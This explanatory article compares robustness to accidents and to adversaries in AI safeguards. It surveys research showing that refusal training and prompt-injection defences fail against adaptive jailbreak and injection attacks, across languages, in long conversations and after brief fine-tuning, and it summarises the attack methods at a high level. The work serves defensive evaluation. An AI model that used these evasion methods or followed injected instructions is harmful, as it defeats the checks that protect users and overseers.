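# Robustness to accidents and robustness to adversaries in AI safety mechanisms

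## What it means to withstand accidents and to withstand adversaries

In AI safety, a safeguard is a technical measure meant to prevent or reveal harmful use of an AI system or its output. Developers often describe a safeguard as robust, which can mean two different things. It can mean that the safeguard keeps working through ordinary use, such as when someone crops a photograph for a web page, mistypes a question, or retrains a model for customer service. It can also mean that the safeguard keeps working when someone deliberately tries to get rid of it.

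The distinction predates modern AI. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Ross Anderson and Roger Needham drew it for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for example, a cash machine and a bank check each other. Most engineers can assume that their computer is more or less sound, but a protocol designer has to assume that an opponent controls the network and may make it return the most damaging wrong answer at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham named the first system after Murphy and the second after Satan. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable program has to survive random errors, while a secure one has to survive an intelligent person who keeps trying to make it fail.

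Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframes were busy overnight. The PIN was not linked to the account number, so a thief with a card-encoding machine could put a stranger's account number on his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. Scratches and stray magnets would hardly ever turn one customer's card into a valid card for another's account, so years of wear would not have exposed the flaw. Another such flaw, in a protocol that Needham helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen years, although the exchange containing it was only three messages long once each side had the other's public key.

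AI developers now claim that several kinds of safeguard withstand both accidents and adversaries. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. An output monitor is a separate classifier that screens a model's output and can block it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Provenance marks record where content came from, either as a watermark (a hidden signal in generated content that a matching detector can find) or as signed metadata (a cryptographically signed note attached to a file).

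### The two claims as formulas

Take any safeguard and an item x that it has to handle, such as a prompt, an image or a whole model. Let F(x, t) equal 1 if the safeguard fails on x after a change t, and 0 if it holds. Benign distortions are changes that happen in ordinary use, with no aim of defeating the safeguard. If D is the distribution of items and B the distribution of benign distortions, then

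accidental failure rate = E[ F(x, t) ], with x from D and t from B.

For the second claim, let A(b) be the set of everything an attacker can do within a budget b. Then

adversarial failure rate = E[ max F(x, a) over all a in A(b) ], with x from D.

The only real difference between the two formulas is that the second takes a maximum where the first takes an average. A distortion that defeats the safeguard once in a million cases adds almost nothing to the first. In the second, an item counts as a full failure if any single action in A(b) defeats the safeguard on it, however unlikely that action would be by chance. A safeguard is robust to accidents if the first quantity is low over a stated range of distortions, and robust to adversaries if the second is low for a stated attacker.

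Both formulas come from work on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents both an average case and a worst case. Read literally, its worst case picks one perturbation for the whole set of images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the maximum inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each image. The worst-case formula above does the same, but it still averages over starting inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual measure also takes this average and so guarantees nothing about the worst starting input. If the attacker can also choose the starting input x, one weak input is enough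 for the attack to succeed.

If the attacker could produce every benign distortion, the worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the average rate under benign distortions, so a low true adversarial failure rate means a low accidental one too. If some benign distortions lie outside A(b), the set of changes the attacker can make, neither failure rate bounds the other. For example, fog over a road sign changes the image far more than an attacker limited to tiny pixel changes could.

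The maximum is also harder to measure than the average. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average. The maximum can't be estimated this way, and computing it exactly for image classifiers under small perturbations is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical for large networks. Researchers instead report the success rate of the best attack they found. The true adversarial failure rate is at least that high and may be much higher, so errors in this kind of test make the safeguard look more robust than it is.

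### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

The threat model describes the set A(b) by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. If a company says only that its watermark is robust, it can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. A claim to withstand every attack would be false, because an attacker could always paint over the whole picture.

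The attacker's access usually matters most. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers set in training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Under the rule Carlini and colleagues propose, an attack from outside the stated threat model does not break the defence, though it may well show that the defence is of little practical use.

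Since 1883, cryptographers have had a principle for how much to assume an attacker knows. That year, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The reason is largely that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design.

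Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. For example, the random numbers a system draws anew for each input may be kept secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution. But if the system adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker who can work out the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector, so that vector doesn't qualify as a secret.

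### Three worked examples

A checksum is a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it, so that the receiver can repeat the computation and compare the results. A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a message that interference has scrambled at random passes by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. A checksum alone gives no protection against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, because the rule is public and needs no key.

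WEP, the encryption scheme in the early Wi-Fi standard 802.11, relied on a checksum to prevent tampering. It attached a 32-bit checksum of a common type, CRC-32, to each packet of data and encrypted the two together, so a forger could not read the message or simply recompute its checksum. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that a forger could alter the message without doing either. CRC-32 is linear, meaning that c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y), where c is the checksum and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. The change in the checksum therefore depends only on the change to the message. WEP's cipher also worked by exclusive-or, so flipping bits in the encrypted packet flipped the same bits in the decrypted one. An attacker within radio range, with equipment that could transmit altered packets, could flip any bits of an unknown message and adjust the checksum to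 match, and the receiver would find it correct every time.

The same 32-bit checksum failed once in 4.3 billion cases against noise and in every case against a forger. A 64-bit checksum of the same kind would have made failures against noise another 4.3 billion times rarer, but it would still have failed against a forger every time. The longer encryption keys that some vendors offered did not prevent forgery either. Borisov and colleagues recommended a message authentication code, which is a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key. Wool (2004) reports in *A Note on the Fragility of the “Michael” Message Integrity Code* that the draft of the successor standard, 802.11i, addressed the weakness.

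A linear classifier assigns an input x to one of two classes according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. In d dimensions, it computes f(x) = w·x + b and checks the sign. The worst-case push, which is the shortest one that moves x to the boundary, runs along the direction w and has length r. A push in another direction v needs a length of r / |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between v and w. If v is random, the average of cos² θ is 1/d, because the squares of the d coordinates of a unit vector add up to one and all have the same average. A typical |cos θ| is then around 1/√d, so a random push has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case push.

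A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. A classifier for such images could withstand noise hundreds of times larger than the change an attacker needs.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the √d relation for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to classifiers with gently curved boundaries and to attackers with partial control. If the attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls from √d to about √(d/m). Control over a random 1% of the dimensions therefore reduces it to about 10. In tests on four image networks, with subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the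 predicted ones. A disturbance that is almost entirely random can still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it.

Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.1% of attempts and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. That chance reaches 50% after about 690 attempts and 99% after about 4,600. The attack success rate, the share of cases in which an attack succeeds, is therefore 0.1% if one counts attempts and 63% if one counts targets that each receive 1,000 attempts. Readers can learn little from a published rate unless they know which was counted.

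Real attempts are not independent, and the correlation between them can help either the attacker or the defender. If one request in 1,000 always gets through and the rest never do, the average success rate is again 0.1%, but repeating a blocked request gains nothing. An attacker who rewords the request each time gets back towards a 63% chance of success over 1,000 attempts, and one who learns from each refusal can do better. The defender's tests may reveal very little about rare failures, because a clean run only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

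### How image classifiers came to have two tests

Researchers first met most of these difficulties with image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify an object it had just recognised. A large literature on such "adversarial examples" followed. Most papers on defences used the same setup, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it by no more than a small fixed distance, such as 8/255 of the brightness scale at any pixel.

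Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark for how well neural networks handle image damage that no attacker caused. It applies 15 types of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. These 75 conditions are the same for every network, so anyone can rerun the test and compare scores.

The attack results were much less stable. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that just three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. By early 2019 there were hundreds of defence papers, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. That paper used adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images.

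Many defences failed because they blocked the usual attack without removing the network's errors. That attack follows the gradient, the slope that indicates which small change to the image will increase the network's error fastest. The defences flattened or scrambled the gradient, so the attack no longer worked. But an attacker who knew of the defence could still find the errors in another way, such as by estimating the slope from the network's answers.

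Carlini and colleagues concluded that developers learn very little from a fixed attack set, a list of known attacks replayed unchanged. A meaningful test uses an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular safeguard. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign they named hardness inversion, in which a defence scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a score means that the stronger attacker's search missed attacks that would have worked. Developers of language models later returned to fixed attack sets, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve of their defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

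### Whether the two kinds of error are linked

However, Ford and colleagues found that accidents and attacks on classifiers expose the same underlying errors. In their study, adversarial examples were no closer to ordinary images than expected, given how often the networks failed in random noise.

For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. If noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image (32 by 32 pixels), a typical noisy copy lies at distance 5.54, more than twenty times as far. Ford and colleagues measured real networks and found that the relation held approximately for most test images. They also used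 the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for any model, at least half of all noisy images must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Those errors can be far away only if the network's error rate in noise is practically zero.

Training results also suggested that the two kinds of robustness are related. Adversarial training made networks more robust to random noise, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attack. A set of published defences that later work had broken did not improve robustness to noise, so a simple test of robustness to accidents would have exposed them.

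Ford and colleagues themselves reported several limits to the link. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time, compared with about 85% for an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network also did worse on images with fog. On a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved resistance to small attacks but not to noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. It also cites an argument that resistance to small added changes has no bearing on resistance to rotation and shifting.

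These results are compatible. In the √d relation, the noise distance and the attack distance rise and fall together, but the noise distance remains far larger. Failure in noise is therefore good evidence that an attacker will succeed, but a classifier that withstands noise may well fail under attack. This link comes from the geometry of classifiers, so other safeguards may not share it. For example, replacing WEP's checksum with a keyed code of the same length would have stopped the forger but detected random damage only about as well as before.

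Even the figure for accidental distortions holds only for the distortions tested. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images and found it 57% accurate on photographs with the heaviest noise. Saving the same noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files reduced its accuracy to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference and no attacker was involved.

### Attackers nobody has met

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the research on defences for a different reason. They argued that most of it dealt with "abstract, toy games". More than fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to keep their changes imperceptible, and could not find a convincing one. The usual example was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car would misread it. They answered that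 an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even when there is no attacker.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they are free to submit, instead of assuming that they can make only small changes to a given input. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer or malware author can create an input from scratch, provided it delivers a working payload. A thief holding a face-locked phone can show it anything. It also matters who moves first, because a defender who has seen the attacks can train on them, while one who must commit to a design before the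 attacker starts has to anticipate every attack.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change game is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as an exercise because a system that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one. This is a sound reason to use the game to find weaknesses. However, passing it is little evidence that a system can withstand a freer attacker, which is the kind AI safeguards mostly face. A person removing a watermark only needs the picture to remain usable. A person trying to get past refusal training can word the request in any way, as long as the answer is right.

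## Refusal training and prompt defences: fixed attack sets against adaptive attackers

Refusal training usually comes late in a chat model's development, once the model can already follow instructions. Developers write or generate conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, then train the model further on them. In the training data for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for instance, answers to harmful requests pair a refusal statement with a reason for refusing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y to a request x is a product:

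p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't give the model a rule for deciding which requests are harmful. The model has to generalise from the training examples, and developers can only find out how far it does so by testing.

The formula also helps to explain why models are worse at refusing once a harmful answer is under way. Most training examples put the refusal at the very start, so models get little training in refusing later. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) made models continue from the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.

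### Ordinary variation in harmful requests

Harmful requests undergo benign distortions too. Someone who wants something dangerous may also type badly, or speak Yoruba.

Refusals vary even when the prompt stays the same, because models normally choose each token partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls the amount of randomness). The model refused 83% of the time, but the outcome changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. With a different automated judge, that share was 27%.

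Typing errors had a small effect on refusals. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared the answers of three small open models to clean and misspelt versions of 49 harmful requests. One misspelt version had about three typos per message, and the other had a typo in every second word. Misspelling changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 comparisons, 15 times towards compliance and 12 times towards refusal. Most of the 15 changes towards compliance came from the heavily misspelt version, which hardly anyone would type by accident.

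For rewording, too, the average refusal rate obscures differences between requests. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) started from about 65 requests that each of two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused. He varied each request 25 times without adapting the variants to the models' answers. The models refused 95.6% and 94.7% of the variants, yet 28% and 32% of the requests got at least a partial answer at least once. If failures had been independent, those shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so the failures must cluster on particular requests. Requests for the text of a ransomware note succeeded in 16% and 24% of variants, while requests for malware code never succeeded. The study was exploratory, and its variants went somewhat beyond ordinary rewording because they used styles common in jailbreak research, such as giving the model a role.

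Translation can do far more damage. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes and similar bodies, tested two older open models in ten languages and found that safety in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Two other papers found much larger gaps in other languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the time in English and 35 to 55% in four West African languages, but these figures are rough because there were only 14 prompts per language.

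In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the model refused harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages even though their harmfulness was still detectable in its internal states, so a failure to understand doesn't fully explain the drop in refusals. Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe, because a useless answer to a misread question passes a test that counts only harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to restate harmful goals in English. They succeeded for 99.2% of goals given in English but for only 10 to 48% in four lower-resource languages.

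People also mix languages within one request. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated either the instruction or the harmful content and left the rest in English. Refusal rates for the two versions differed by less than 2 points on GPT-5.4-mini, but by 13.7 points on Mistral Small 4 in Spanish.

Longer conversations weaken refusal too. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which a user said they meant to treat themselves and then asked follow-up questions. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26% at the first turn to 63% at the second. Of the conversations that began safely, 61% later turned unsafe, with rates ranging from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pressing for harmful content. Nearly all responses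 were safe at first, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so their rates can't be compared directly, but *TAF-MED* shows that a patient's follow-up questions can make answers much less safe without any hostile intent.

Newer models do not improve on every measure discussed here. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

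The accidental failure rate of refusal training depends on how the prompt is changed. It is low for typos and can exceed one half when the prompt is in a language with little training data. Attackers can make the same changes deliberately, so the adversarial failure rate is at least as high as the accidental one.

### Replaying old attacks

Most published tests of refusal use neither ordinary variation nor a live opponent. They use a fixed attack set, typically a list of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what it should refuse) that worked on earlier models. If L is the list, the test measures

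fixed-set failure rate = E[ max F(x, a) over all a in L ].

This has the same form as the adversarial failure rate, but with the short list L in place of A(b), everything the attacker could do. If the attacker could use every attack on the list, the result is a lower bound on the adversarial rate. A high failure rate on the list therefore proves that a safeguard is weak, but a low one proves only that these particular attacks fail, and their inventors tuned them against other targets.

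Developers still report a good score on a fixed attack set as adversarial robustness because the prompts are hostile and each of them once worked. The test also takes little compute, is repeatable, and lets developers compare defences. Live attacks on language models take much more compute. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a standard gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix. When developers did run an optimiser against their own defence, they mostly used a generic one without adapting it to that defence.

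A fixed attack set is also a weaker test if the defender has trained on similar material. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the plain one. The training data are 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions from a public collection, and the test uses 100 different requests in the same format. This test can show whether the model generalises to new requests, but not whether it generalises to new kinds of disguise.

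### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve recent, well-known defences that cover a wide range of techniques. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, aim to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The other ten aim to stop prompt injection, where someone else plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a calendar entry. Refusal training offers little help against prompt injection because the planted instruction may look harmless. For example, it may be to send a short email, which assistants do routinely, so the model has to notice that the user didn't ask for it.

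The twelve fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO uses optimisation to find a protective prompt that blocks known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
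- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs an assistant a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same actions again, the instruction must have come from the data.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access: white-box attackers, black-box attackers who see the model's scores for each possible output, and black-box attackers who see only the final text.

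All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose candidates, score them, and use the best to improve the next round. They ran this loop in four ways. The gradient method, which they used only against RPO, follows the slope of the model's error, as image attacks do. In the reinforcement learning method, an attacking model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per target, and learns from the results. In the search method, a language model uses feedback to rewrite earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per target. In the fourth method, people devise the attacks.

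For that, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated office, chat and travel tasks. They could watch the assistant at work, but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Together they beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search method also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29, and the best individual to try them all succeeded on 75%.

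However, most individual submissions failed. The success rate was as high as 43.7% against Spotlighting on one model, but at most 2.4% against MELON on any model. As with the repeated attempts in the previous section, a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still fail on every target.

The table shows how each defence performed against fixed and adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, and the table marks the two of these results that Nasr and colleagues state in their text. The other numerical entries under fixed attacks come from their replay of AgentDojo's standard attack template. A dash means that they show the defence's original rate only in a chart. Ranges cover four underlying models or, for RPO, two attack methods. Except for Data Sentinel, the adaptive figures give the share of targets on which the attack succeeded.

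| Defence | Family | Aimed against | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreaks | – | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 2% (original), 5% (replay) | 96% |
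| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | Near-zero missed attacks (original) | Missed every attack; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | Prompt injection | 0–23% | 71–95% |

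Nasr and colleagues report that attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. This is true of some models, but the 1% figure makes the defences look more effective against fixed attacks than they generally were. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template succeeded on 30% of targets with no defence and on 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting did almost nothing. The 1% came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on which the attack success rate was only 5% without Spotlighting.

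The results for GPT-5 Mini show the problem with fixed attack sets most clearly. The template had a 0% success rate in all eight configurations, including the one with no defence, so a developer who relied on it could not have told them apart. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of targets with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 81% with Protect AI.

### How much the twelve failures prove

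Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have large computing resources because they wanted to test whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They also followed Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the design. One could object that any defence will fall to an attacker with unlimited computing resources. They accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology, which rules out defences that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day.

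When the search attack succeeded, it usually needed few queries. The median successful search took 14 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, and the highest median in the study was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. The objection has more force against the reinforcement learning attacks, which involved training an attacking model. A filter's value also depends on what the defender needs. A company that can close an account after a few suspicious requests may benefit from a filter that makes the attacker try 50 times instead of 13, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. But the filters also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%.

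The figures also can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence as its original paper had, and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. RPO's 98% and PIGuard's 71% therefore come from different tasks and different attackers. Even within AgentDojo, they ran each search once on a sample of 80 cases, and they expect a good deal of variation between runs.

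The most important limit is the choice of defences. The twelve were not a random sample, so the failure of all twelve is weak evidence of what share of all defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues also left out "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Attacks on such a design were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful, but they are an exception to any claim that no defence works.

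Despite these caveats, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a defence with a near-zero score on a fixed attack set can still fail almost completely against an adaptive attacker. A few clear counterexamples are enough to establish this, however the researchers chose them. The evidence is much stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, where it comes from two defences.

### Tests since October 2025

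More recently, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests, sent through their ordinary text interface. A jailbreak counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed disguises, applied to every request, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An adaptive tree search, in which an attacking model revises its prompts after seeing the replies, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. It succeeded on 8.8% of requests to the newer Fable 5.1, although with a different attacking model.

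The first pair of rates counts attempts and the second counts requests, which exaggerates the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. But even if every success with a fixed disguise had been on a different request, those disguises would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The gap therefore persists in much stronger models, though success rates are far lower than in the table above. The lower rates may be partly due to the attack, since Franco's search went only three levels deep and had no human help.

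Researchers who propose new defences vary in how far they use adaptive testing. Zhang and colleagues published Any-Depth Alignment in the same month as "The Attacker Moves Second", to address a weakness they had found in refusals that come only at the start of an answer. Their method inserts the tokens that normally mark the beginning of the assistant's turn at intervals during the answer. These tokens either prompt the model to refuse or allow a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal state clearly. With the probe, the average success rate of four known attacks on Gemma 2 9B fell from over 50% to 2%.

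Two of those four attacks, PAIR and TAP, adjust their prompts to a model's replies, but the main text of *Any-Depth Alignment* describes no attack tuned against the probe itself. Such an attack would have to draw out a harmful answer while keeping the internal signal looking harmless. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which gradient-based attacks did this to other defences that read internal states. The 2% is therefore best read as a result for existing attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* takes a better approach. It breaks a published defence of this kind, rebuilds it and tests the new version against adaptive attacks.

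Later studies have retested older defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well on fixed attacks, while adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is lower than most rates in the table, which shows how much adaptive results depend on the attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests published jailbreak defences against an attacker who knows each one, and names the one defence it lacked the budget to attack adaptively. It attributes its results to a harder test and does not present them as a correction of the original papers, whose figures may be accurate for the attacks they used.

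## Refusal training after fine-tuning: accidental loss and deliberate removal

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike the attacks in the previous section, which changed only its input. It means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job, such as summarising conversations or answering customers in a company's house style.

Some companies fine-tune a private copy of their model on examples a customer uploads, then let the customer use the copy without releasing its parameters. Other developers publish their models' parameters, as Meta does with Llama. Anyone can then fine-tune these open-weight models on any data, and the developer cannot inspect the data or recall the model.

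The procedure is the same whether someone wants a better customer-service bot or a model that refuses nothing, so fine-tuning can be a benign distortion or an attack. Given requests xᵢ and wanted answers yᵢ, it adjusts the parameters to minimise

− Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

which makes the wanted answers more probable. The sum covers only the new examples. If these contain no harmful requests and no refusals, losing the habit of refusal does not raise the sum, and nothing in the training prevents the loss.

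### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured the damage to refusal training in two leading models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service OpenAI offers customers, and Llama-2-7B-Chat from its published parameters. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5.

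The experiments used three kinds of training data. The harmful sets paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The identity-changing set had ten handwritten conversations, none with harmful content, in which the assistant took on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The ordinary sets were Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions about images.

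The table gives the share of harmful requests whose answers scored 5, before and after fine-tuning. The sizes listed for the ordinary datasets are those of the public releases.

| Training data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful | 50 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
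| Identity-changing | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | about 52,000 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | about 15,000 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | about 150,000 | – | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. The identity-changing figures are the highest over several lengths of training. The test requests for those figures addressed the model by its new identity, but both models had a rate of 0% on the same requests before training, so the wording alone does not explain the results. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

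Refusal training failed against accidents as well as adversaries in these experiments. After a single pass of fine-tuning meant only to improve instruction-following, models gave the most harmful kind of answer to between 12% and 32% of harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

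How much refusal survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the model and the task, so an accidental failure rate for refusal training means little without a list of the training jobs it covers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three narrower tasks. The share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries and to 15.4% after training on database queries, but only to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B stayed below 3% on all three. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same mathematics problems substantially weakened refusal in two later models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did.

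### Why the first few words matter

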